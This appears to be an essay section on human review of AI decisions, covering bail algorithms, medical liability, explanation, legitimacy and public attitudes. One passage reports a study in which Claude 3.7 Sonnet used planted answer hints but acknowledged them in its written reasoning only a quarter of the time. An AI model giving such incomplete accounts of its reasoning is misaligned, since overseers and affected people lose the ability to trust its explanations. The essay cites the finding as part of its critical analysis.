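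Kentucky judges already saw an algorithm's prediction of each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011, they also began to see a recommendation against cash bail for defendants with low or moderate predicted risk. High-risk defendants got no recommendation. The predictions stayed the same, so the recommendations gave judges no new information about a defendant's risk. If judges cared only about predicting misconduct, their decisions shouldn't have changed.

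Albright compared the change in decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants over the same period. A second comparison included only defendants just below and just above the cutoff, before and after June 2011. The recommendations raised the share of defendants whom judges released without cash bail by 10 to 15 percentage points, an increase of about 50%.

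Albright's explanation is that if a judge waived cash bail and the defendant then committed a violent crime, the judge could now point to the recommendation, and some of the blame would go to the legislature behind it.

A simple calculation shows how this can change a decision. Suppose needlessly detaining a defendant costs the judge J, counting both the judge's concern for the defendant and any blame, and a release that goes wrong costs R. If the chance of misconduct is p, the judge should expect to lose p × R by releasing the defendant and (1 − p) × J by detaining them. Release is the better choice for the judge when

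p < J / (J + R)

If J is 1 and R is 3, the judge releases defendants whose risk is below 25%. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame enough to lower R to 1, the cutoff rises to 50%, even though the defendants' risk hasn't changed.

The reverse can happen when an algorithm recommends detention. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model decision-makers for whom a mistake is worse if it goes against the recommendation. These decision-makers follow recommendations too often, even when they have information the algorithm lacks. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the recommendation when the algorithm's prediction is uncertain, so that people use their own information where it's most likely to help.

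Albright's evidence that blame played a role is indirect, because nobody observed what the judges were thinking. Some may have followed the recommendations out of respect for the legislature, or because following a default takes less effort. Black defendants gained less from the recommendations than white defendants with the same risk scores, mainly because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendations less often. Albright suggests that those judges may have expected less political cover.

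Blame is a crude incentive because it falls on the errors people can see. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime may end up in the news, but one who detains someone needlessly never finds out that the detention was unnecessary. Medicine has a milder version of this problem, since a missed cancer usually comes to light and a needless biopsy rarely leads to a lawsuit. Reviewers under this pressure may guard against visible errors more than the harms justify.

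The Kentucky results also complicate the earlier suggestion that people override AI more when they are legally responsible for the decision. If reviewers expect more blame for overriding the system than for following it, responsibility should make them override it less. With a very accurate system, fewer overrides could bring the accuracy of the final decisions closer to the system's, but only because reviewers have stopped checking its decisions.

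### Who would be liable under the AMA's proposal

There is disagreement in US medicine about who should be liable when the use of AI leads to harm. In 2024 guidance quoted by JD Supra, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license and discipline physicians, said that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any resulting harm. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the American Medical Association objected, telling Law360 that this would create a new duty for physicians and that liability should be shared. He told TechNation that liability should often fall on the developer, the vendor, or the organisation that bought or installed the system, rather than the person using it.

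On November 9, 2026, the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy of campaigning for laws that shield physicians from liability for not using an AI tool or for rejecting its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If a defective AI product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the physician. Vesti.ru's *Axios*, a Russian summary of Axios's coverage, adds that the AMA would also hold institutions liable if they require staff to use such systems.

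The proposal would make it harder to use physicians as a crumple zone. It would also free them from half of the bind that Medical Protection describes, because they could reject a recommendation without fearing a lawsuit for it. If physicians are good at spotting a system's errors, this freedom should help patients.

It has a serious weakness when the system is more accurate than the physician. In the earlier example of a 95% accurate system, 68 of 1,000 patients got a wrong answer after review. The reviewer overrode a right answer in 38 of those cases and let the system's error through in the other 30.

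The AMA's policy would protect the physician in the 38 cases of wrongful override, at least from a claim based on having rejected the AI's advice. A patient might still have a claim if the treatment was negligent on other grounds. In the other 30 cases, the vendor would be liable if the product was defective. But a system sold as 95% accurate is expected to be wrong 5% of the time, so a court may not find it defective for making one of those errors. Many of the 68 patients could therefore have no one to sue. Removing the penalty for overriding the AI could also lead to more overrides, and with this system and this reviewer, most overrides are mistakes.

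A separate AMA framework, released in October 2026, offers a better principle. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, how much each party answers for depends on what it had the power to decide, how far it controlled the system, what it knew about the risks, and whether it could have stopped or limited the harm. Under this principle, the vendor would answer for defects and concealed weaknesses. The hospital would answer for the errors it expected when it chose the system, and for a review process that it knew, or should have known, was adding more errors. Physicians would answer for careless overrides and for errors they had the time and information to catch.

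The AMA also wants physicians to keep the final say, which makes it harder to shift liability to vendors. A vendor can argue that a physician saw the recommendation and could have rejected it but didn't, and this argument gets stronger as the physician's review becomes more meaningful. US courts already accept a related argument about drugs, where a manufacturer can generally meet its duty to warn patients by warning their physicians.

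## Explanation: whether the reasons must be human reasons

Whoever answers for a decision has to explain it. If only a person can give the explanation, an organisation may need a reviewer even when the reviewer makes the decisions less accurate. But "explanation" can mean at least four things, and a reviewer is much better placed to provide some than others.

### Four things people call an explanation

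Suppose a bank's AI system refuses someone a $10,000 loan.

The bank could describe the system's *workings*, meaning how it got from the application to the refusal. Its engineers may have a record of every calculation. But a list of ten million multiplications wouldn't show that the refusal was sensible or that the system predicts defaults well, and it wouldn't help the applicant.

A *justification* gives reasons in favour of the refusal. A loan officer might note in the file that the applicant already spends half her income on debt repayments, and that people in that position often can't repay. That could be a good reason to refuse her even if the system refused her because of her postcode. The officer may know nothing about the system's accuracy, and the applicant may never see the file.

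The bank might instead have *evidence of correctness*. Perhaps it once lent to a random sample of the people its system would have refused, and 30% of them defaulted, compared with 4% of those the system approved. This gives the bank good grounds for relying on the system, even if nobody knows what about this applicant led to the refusal.

Finally, the bank could give her a *usable statement*, such as that she would have got the loan with $2,000 less card debt. She can pay off the debt, or object if the bank has recorded it wrongly. The bank can work out what would have changed the decision by rerunning the system with different numbers, without understanding how it works or knowing whether its threshold makes sense.

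*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists six types of explanation, one of which covers whom to contact for a human review. A rule that only demands "explainable AI" therefore doesn't specify which types it requires.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that evidence of correctness can matter more than the other kinds of explanation. He says doctors often lack the knowledge of causes that lets a structural engineer justify the design of a bridge, though critics of opaque AI expect doctors to justify their advice in the same way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood.

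Plausible explanations have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show they were wrong. London concludes that testing whether something works should come before explaining why. He writes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless their benefits make up for their extra errors.

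He wants hospitals to use each system only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, after trials that compare it with standard care on outcomes patients care about. Most of the diagnostic studies in the August 2026 dispute would not meet this standard, because they scored answers and did not measure patients' health.

Pneumonia is a harder case for London. Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as *less* likely to die than those without it. This was true of the patients in the records, because hospitals had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma. London answers that the prediction was accurate and that the mistake was using it to answer a different question. He's right, but researchers caught the mistake because one of the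 models was simple enough to read.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, reply to the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that clinicians may prefer a system they can follow to a more accurate one they can't. An accurate system helps nobody if clinicians ignore it, which is a good reason to value interpretability when a clinician makes the final decision. That reason doesn't apply to a system that acts without a clinician. Blackman, reviewing the medical debate in 2025, takes almost the opposite view, finding a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

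### Whether accuracy and explanation really conflict

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations usually don't have to give up accuracy to use an *interpretable* model, one simple enough for a person to follow. She recommends such models over the common practice of using a second, simpler model to explain a *black box*, a model too complex to follow. The simpler model only approximates the black box. If the two agree on 90% of loan applications, one applicant in ten gets an explanation of a decision that the bank's system didn't make.

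*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a system and make more accurate decisions with it. It is plausible that they help understanding, but the claim that they improve accuracy needs evidence, since the 106 pooled experiments found no significant benefit from explanations.

Rudin mainly argues that an interpretable model is often just as accurate as a black box. When the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or past arrests, many models tend to predict about equally well, and some are likely to be simple. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with a secret formula. Babic and colleagues disagree, writing that the black box remains the basis for decisions "because it is typically the most accurate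 one" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

For data that fit in a table, later evidence supports Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) compared seven interpretable models with seven standard machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

Images are harder. In 2024, Rudin and her colleagues published AsymMirai, a simplified version of Mirai, which predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms. AsymMirai bases its score on differences between the left and right breasts, and a radiologist can look at the places it compares. In predicting cancer within a year, it had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.84 for Mirai. The margins of error overlapped, but if the gap is real, a hospital that chose AsymMirai would rank some high-risk women too low.

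Nobody seems to have built an interpretable model that comes close to the large language models in the August dispute at open-ended language work. So although the conflict has mostly disappeared for loans and bail scores, London's argument still matters for the systems most likely to outperform doctors. Being interpretable also doesn't make a model good. Dane County's bail score is a short list of points, but following it alone would have led to more needless bail than the judge imposed.

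### What people need in order to plan and object

London and Rudin mostly discuss explanation as a way to get better decisions. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that the people affected by a decision have a claim to an explanation. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns the charge against him, so he can't contest it, and he can't obey rules he doesn't know. He lacks *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent your interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and hold them to account for mistakes. Vredenburgh argues that institutions people can't avoid, such as courts and benefits agencies, are fair and legitimate only if people can do these things.

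She also argues that evidence of a mistake isn't enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and if they knew only the colour, they couldn't tell what the test measured or whether it was a fair reason to reject them.

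She proposes a fairly modest duty. An institution must state its rule and the main reasons for it, and tell people what they generally need to do to satisfy it, with free expert help if necessary. It doesn't have to disclose its code or anyone's motives. She shows why this can be enough with the example of an Australian welfare program that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, then sent debt notices to people who seemed to have earned too much while on benefits. Anyone with seasonal work could have spotted the error after hearing that rule, without knowing what any official was thinking.

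This right therefore doesn't require a human decision-maker. Vredenburgh even allows an institution to decide with a complex algorithm and explain the decision with simpler rules. Rudin's objection is strongest here, because someone might spend two years trying to satisfy a rule that the algorithm doesn't follow in their case. An institution could avoid this by using an interpretable model, or by promising to accept anyone who satisfies the rule it announces. The promise might reduce accuracy somewhat, but it would make the explanation true.

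Other philosophers reject the right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, argues that people have no such right in most cases, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* doubts that anyone can extract the explanations people want from complex systems, and proposes judging the systems by their outcomes. Outcomes are the proper test for whether to adopt a system, but they don't help a person find out whether it got their own case wrong.

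Vredenburgh's argument is also stronger for loans than for diagnoses, because people don't plan their lives around qualifying for a diagnosis as they might for a loan. A patient mostly needs to know what the diagnosis means for them and how sure the clinic is of it.

### Whether a reviewer can supply the reasons

When an AI system is more accurate than its human reviewer, it is difficult for the reviewer to provide whatever explanation the system lacks, though many people expect this of reviewers. Suppose the system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer, working alone, is right in 850. Then in at least 100 cases the system is right and the reviewer would have been wrong. In each of those, the reviewer must either override a right answer or approve one that they wouldn't have reached.

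Sometimes a reviewer can see why the AI's answer is right once they have it. A doctor who hadn't thought of a rare disease may realise that it explains both the rash and the odd blood result. That is a real justification for the diagnosis, even if the AI suggested it first. But if the system relies on a pattern in a scan that no radiologist can see, the reviewer can't tell why the answer is right. Any reasons they give will probably be a *rationalisation*, an argument made afterwards for a conclusion reached some other way.

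People can give fluent reasons that played no part in their decisions. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographed faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed over the face the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning features that only the rejected face had. Reviewers may be more alert when a patient's health is at stake.

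Experts can also be wrong about how they made decisions that really were their own. Evans, Harries and colleagues (1995) asked general practitioners whether they would prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to 130 imaginary patients, then worked out statistically which facts had influenced each doctor. The doctors tended to say they used more facts than their decisions showed. Mandeep Dhami (2003) found a similar gap between official reasons and practice in two London courts. Under English law, magistrates were supposed to weigh many factors when deciding on bail, but a rule that used only a few, such as the prosecution's request, predicted most of their decisions.

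An organisation can't solve this by asking the AI for its reasons. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. That model is now old, but a newer model's account of its own workings would need the same kind of test.

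An organisation can test reviewers' explanations by planting errors among the AI's answers, as it might already do to keep reviewers alert. If reviewers justify wrong answers as readily and convincingly as right ones, their reasons are no evidence that an answer is right. They may still be good at putting a result into terms a patient can use, but they don't need the power to override the result to do that.

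### Proofs that a computer has checked and nobody fully understands

Mathematics now has a clear example of evidence that a result is correct without human understanding of the proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Instead of a paper, he released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel uses basic axioms to check the logic for gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

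According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed asking four questions about any such proof: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Riemann proof passed all four. The statement was a one-line definition already in Lean's mathematical library, and Alpöge hadn't written it.

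Yet Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge doesn't understand all the arguments in the proof. Understanding may come soon, since unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) says that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft guide to the proof's methods. But mathematicians didn't need that understanding to know that the proof was correct. Human checking can give less certainty than a computer check. A proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, appeared in 1998. Twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. A computer check removed the remaining doubt in 2014.

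Many mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, not just know that it is. In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding and insight. Three days earlier, OpenAI had released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The paper was 166 pages long but gave little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*. One signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compared such results to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

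Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but doesn't think AI threatens it. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept results such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof covers thousands of pages, too many for any one person to absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way.

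This dispute is about what mathematics is for, and medicine has a different purpose. A patient with pneumonia wants to recover, whether or not anyone understands how the system recognised the disease. The medallists' worry still applies to medicine as a science, because doctors who don't understand their results may struggle to ask new questions. That's a good reason to study how accurate systems reach their answers, but having a doctor sign each diagnosis doesn't help with that research.

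Hospitals and courts can rarely get the kind of certainty that Lean provides. Lean can check a proof because definitions fix exactly what the statement means and which steps are allowed. Whether a patient has pneumonia depends on the state of their lungs, and valid reasoning from their record can still lead to the wrong diagnosis if an entry is wrong or nobody ran a necessary test. Courts also face disputed facts, and often have to decide what a word like "reasonable" means in the case before them. A computer can verify some parts of these decisions, such as the arithmetic behind a dose or a benefit payment. But even if a computer had verified every sum in the Australian welfare program, many of the debts would still have been wrong, because the rule used to calculate them was wrong.

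Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that nobody has the right answer at the time of a decision, since anyone who had it wouldn't need the AI's prediction. They argue that a good track record, along with other evidence that the process is reliable, can still justify accepting an output. This justification is much weaker than a proof. Lean checked every step of one particular argument, whereas a clinic whose system is right 99% of the time doesn't know which patient in each hundred has the wrong diagnosis.

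## Legitimacy: whether people are owed a human decision

A court that jails someone, or an agency that cuts off their benefits, needs the right to impose its decision as well as good reason to believe the decision is correct. An AI system's good track record can provide that reason, but critics of automated decisions often say that only a person can have that right, however accurate the system is.

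A decision procedure has *legitimacy* if it gives the people affected reason to accept its results, including results they dislike. It has *perceived legitimacy* if people regard it as fair and acceptable, which is what surveys measure. People may trust a corrupt court because they don't know about the bribes, or distrust an honest one because they lost their case. So a survey in which most people want human judges doesn't prove that they are owed human judges, though it is a good reason to find out what worries them.

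### Why knowing best is not enough

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund describes the *expert/boss fallacy*, the mistake of inferring that people who know what should be done have the right to make others do it. He replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's expertise. Most people never consented to the state's power over them, so courts and agencies need some other basis for that power.

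Estlund proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones, though it need not be acceptable to crazy or vicious ones. On this view, even if Catholics were right about God's will, that wouldn't entitle them to rule atheists. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he applies this to the idea of giving educated voters more votes. A citizen could reasonably worry that educated people share a bias that nobody has thought to test for. People could have the same worry about an AI system with excellent test results.

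But Estlund mainly discusses moral and political expertise, which is hard to demonstrate to people who doubt it. A court can publish a test of how well a system predicts missed court dates, and reasonable people could accept the result. They could still disagree about how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime, and an accuracy test doesn't give anyone the right to decide that for them.

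Estlund's question also applies to human reviewers. A judge's authority over a defendant comes from the law that created the court and the judge's appointment under it, not simply from being human. A legislature could in principle authorise an AI system too. Inferring a system's right to decide from its greater accuracy alone commits the expert/boss fallacy, but avoiding that fallacy doesn't require a human decision-maker.

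Accuracy still matters in Estlund's view. He thinks a jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong, so a jailer shouldn't free a convict whom he privately believes innocent. But it binds them partly because trials tend to get the right answer. A coin flip would be perfectly fair, but it would give nobody a reason to obey the result. A legitimate procedure doesn't have to be the most accurate one available, so a court could keep human judges who were somewhat less accurate than a machine. Keeping them would be much harder to defend if they were barely better than chance.

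*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a reply to Estlund by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who argues that people can lose authority by being incompetent, even if being competent doesn't give them authority. Brennan is writing about ignorant voters. A judge who does a little worse than the best software isn't incompetent in that sense, but one who regularly makes an accurate system's decisions worse comes closer.

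### Judgment by someone who could be in your place

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) defends human judgment on the basis of democratic equality, and predicts that the argument that humans catch machines' errors will "wear thin" as technology improves. In a democracy, the paper argues, people who make decisions should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves. A juror could one day be a defendant, and this should make the juror think "there but for the grace of god". The paper suggests that courts will be ready for robot judges when they also have robot defendants.

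Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that this reversibility makes mercy possible. They think a humane legal system needs mercy and that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal matters because it serves other ends, which a court with AI judges might achieve differently. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from being careless about harsh punishments, legislators, who can be prosecuted like anyone else, could decide how harsh an AI judge may be.

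This reply seems right about carelessness, but it doesn't fully answer the point about mercy, because a defendant may want mercy from someone who understands what prison would mean. Mercy matters more in sentencing than in bail, where the judge is mostly predicting what the defendant will do, and it has almost no place in diagnosis.

The argument also requires a person who actually judges the case, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything is not doing that. A court that scored sentencing reviews against a standard with no room for mercy would count every merciful override as an error.

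### Attention to the individual case

Suppose a benefits claimant misses a compulsory appointment because her father is dying. An automated system that records missed appointments but not the reasons for them treats her like everyone else who missed one. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) argues that only human judgment can give her *individual justice*, which means assessing her case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them.

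Binns also cautions that individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that people may apply their judgment unevenly, so that only some claimants get careful attention. The racial disparities in Kentucky's bail decisions suggest that such unevenness is a serious problem.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging the decision rule itself by whether it respects a person's right to be an exception. That depends on how individualised the rule is, how uncertain its conclusion is, and how much harm the decision could do. A rule that sets the price of a concert ticket could pass with little information about the buyer, but one that cuts off someone's income would need to be much more individualised and its conclusion much less uncertain.

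Binns was writing before language models could read a claimant's letter and take her father's illness into account. Philosophers can debate whether such a model judges her case on its merits or only makes a finer generalisation. But her practical complaint was that the system ignored her reason, and a system that gave it proper weight would have resolved that.

### Whether a machine's decision is disrespectful

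Some people feel insulted by a machine's decision, even a correct one, because nobody has thought about them as a person. In a study of automated decisions, one participant who was asked about predicting who will reoffend said, "People can change, and patterns can be broken." Another said that any final decision by a machine was a bad one.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend a more careful version of this view, arguing that decisions about people require weighing emotional and moral considerations, which algorithms aren't ready to do and might never be. Automated decisions also tend to replace what matters with what is easy to measure, which changes the decision itself. But they add that people often perform badly when reviewing algorithmic output. Their argument therefore supports having people make some decisions from the start much more than it supports having them sign off on an algorithm's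 decisions.

Human decision-makers also treat people as statistics, so their decisions can be just as disrespectful as an AI's. An insurer's employee who charges all young drivers more hasn't considered any of them as individuals, and the Cigna doctors who denied claims in batches didn't consider the patients individually either. It could also be disrespectful to give someone a human decision for the sake of their dignity when it is more likely to be wrong and nobody has asked whether they want a human to decide.

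The objection still reflects people's reasonable wish for someone to listen to them and take their situation seriously. An organisation can often provide this without giving the listener a veto over the decision. Listening and deciding are harder to separate when the decision is itself a moral judgment, as when a court decides how much punishment someone deserves.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine decision

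In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and wider harm to society. He concludes that none justifies a general right. Because people design these systems and choose their data, he thinks the real dispute is over when a person gets involved.

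Huq would usually give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, a risk score is *calibrated* if about 30% of the people it rates at 30% risk go on to do what it predicts. Huq means something broader, which includes due process, privacy and equality. He would also keep machines out of decisions that need moral judgment and decisions about qualities that no measurement captures. For example, an employer shouldn't use a machine to evaluate employees if nothing measurable tracks how well they do their jobs.

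Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision lets a person challenge a system that performs badly for people like them, and a successful challenge could help everyone in that group. A right to a human decision helps only those who get a good decision-maker. But Huq's right is hard for individuals to use. Someone refused a benefit knows only about their own refusal, while proving poor calibration takes data on thousands of cases. Most people would need to rely on a regulator, a charity or a class action.

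### A patient, a defendant and a benefits applicant

A patient who prefers a human diagnosis mostly bears the risk herself. She could refuse treatment, so surely she can choose a doctor who is less accurate than a machine, if the clinic tells her the error rates. But a patient who wants the machine's answer without a doctor's check can make the same argument from consent. So respecting patients' choices supports offering a human decision, but not imposing one on everybody.

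A defendant can't refuse to be judged, and the state may lock him up, so the arguments from mercy and role reversal are strongest here. But a human decision may not be in his interest. The bail algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated could have jailed far fewer people than the judges did, so many defendants would have been better off with the algorithm. A court could let the system order release by itself but require a judge's approval to detain anyone.

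That arrangement would probably release some people who go on to commit crimes against others. Criminal courts already accept a similar risk by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, which protects innocent people but means that some guilty people are acquitted. Extra protection for defendants can be fair to everyone else, although a legislature should decide how much to give.

The benefits case is different. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed someone with the power to correct the false record quickly, not mercy or a less accurate human decision.

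If the agency instead made a caseworker decide every claim, eligible people might wait weeks longer for housing. Wrong approvals would also cost taxpayers money, or take homes from other families on the list. Taylor's case is a much stronger argument for having a person available to correct refusals than for having a person decide every claim.

### When other people bear the cost

When a community insists on human decisions, the resulting errors can harm some of its members, as happened in Flint, Michigan. The city had used a highly effective machine-learning tool to find defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from the community, Flint went back to having people choose where to dig. Huq reports that their hit rate was far lower. Each crew that dug up a sound pipe could have been replacing a defective one somewhere else, so other households waited longer for safe water.

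Flint's residents had good reason to distrust official experts, who had assured them that their contaminated water was safe. Estlund holds that reasonable doubts count even when mistaken. But a parent whose house still had lead pipes could just as reasonably object to a slower search for them. Pressure from a majority doesn't justify the delay to that parent, who bears a much larger share of the harm.

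The city might have done better to keep the tool, publish its results and set aside some crews to inspect the homes of residents who doubted those results. Someone can fairly ask for a human decision in their own case if any extra errors will mostly affect them. If the errors will affect other people, those people need a say too, usually through a public body that has seen the error rates and is accountable to them.

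### What people say they want

Research on this predates generative AI. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026) summarises the two best-known results. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who saw an algorithm make even small errors abandoned it for worse human forecasters, an effect called *algorithm aversion*. Logg and colleagues (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, especially on objective tasks, which is called *algorithm appreciation*. In three more recent experiments with 841 people, Schaap found little sign that people avoid algorithms by default. Participants weighed the control they would give up against the benefits, and the balance depended on whether the decision was about money or romance.

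Attitudes can also change quickly. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,514 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. Support for decisions made only by humans rose from 18% to 26%. Something other than ChatGPT could have caused the change, but it would be unwise to treat either figure as fixed.

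Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, the study quoted earlier, asked 777 people in the United States about one of four kinds of decision. The figures show how many found each decision-maker at least somewhat acceptable:

| Decision | Human | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% |
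| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

Few people accepted human decisions about prison, where the philosophical case for them is strongest. This may be because the human in that scenario seems to have been a company employee assessing the risk of reoffending, and many people would reasonably object to a company setting prison sentences at all.

Participants gave these ratings before answering any questions about accuracy, so some who preferred humans may have assumed humans were more accurate. When Bosri and colleagues later asked them to trade accuracy against equal treatment in an automated system, between 68% and 80% chose the more accurate options. However, the researchers used examples of bias such as favouring brunettes, which people may take less seriously than racial bias.

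Evidence also conflicts on who objects most to automated justice. In the prison scenario, people from minority groups found automated decisions less acceptable than others did, though the difference was barely statistically significant. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 US study by Kim and Peng in which people generally preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Neither result supports a general claim about what minorities think.

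### How much accuracy people would give up

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to measuring how much people value having a human present. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having an AI system diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person saw pairs of possible visits and chose one from each pair. The visits varied at random in several ways, including how good the AI was and whether a clinician was present.

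A clinician's presence raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 18.4 percentage points. Compared with an AI worse than a general practitioner, one as good as a general practitioner raised that chance by 19.1 points, and one better than a specialist raised it by 32.5 points. Improving the AI from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's therefore added 13.4 points, less than a clinician's presence did. On average, people seem willing to give up that improvement in accuracy to have a clinician present.

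This probably overstates how much people value a human for reasons other than accuracy. Bracic and colleagues didn't tell participants that a clinician might make the diagnosis worse, and many presumably expected a clinician to improve it. A rash is also a fairly mild problem, and because the visits were imaginary, participants gave up nothing by choosing one over another.

In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*, published in January 2026, patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding whether they needed more treatment. They cared most about the error rate and about having the result checked. Whether a human or an AI did the checking made almost no difference to them, although many commented that a human with AI support should make the final decision. This suggests that some of the demand for human review is a demand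 for a second opinion, which another AI system could perhaps supply.

Other patients want a human for different reasons. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2026), respondents were divided on whether AI would make more errors than doctors, but 71% wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI. Being treated as a person was important to 93%. A clinic could do both and still let the system read the scan.

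The public may not want the kind of review that many rules require. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026) reports a survey of 524 US adults about complex diagnoses. In it, 62.8% put the most trust in a physician working alone, 26.7% in a physician who diagnosed first and then consulted AI, and only 7.8% in an AI diagnosis checked by a physician. An organisation therefore can't cite the public's trust in doctors as evidence that the public trusts doctors to check AI diagnoses.

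### Trust that the review has not earned

Adding a reviewer can still make people more comfortable with AI, even if the reviewer improves nothing. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI tool to plan treatment, but only one has doctors review the plans. Patients may trust the hospital with reviewers more because they assume the doctors catch errors, can explain the plans and can change them. If the doctors can do none of these things, the hospital has gained its patients' trust by misleading them.

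Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that oversight rules give governments and the public a false sense of security in the same way. He proposes that agencies show that their planned oversight works, and get democratic approval for the algorithm, before they use it. Democratic approval would also partly answer Estlund's question, because the agency could cite a public decision to authorise the system as well as the system's accuracy.

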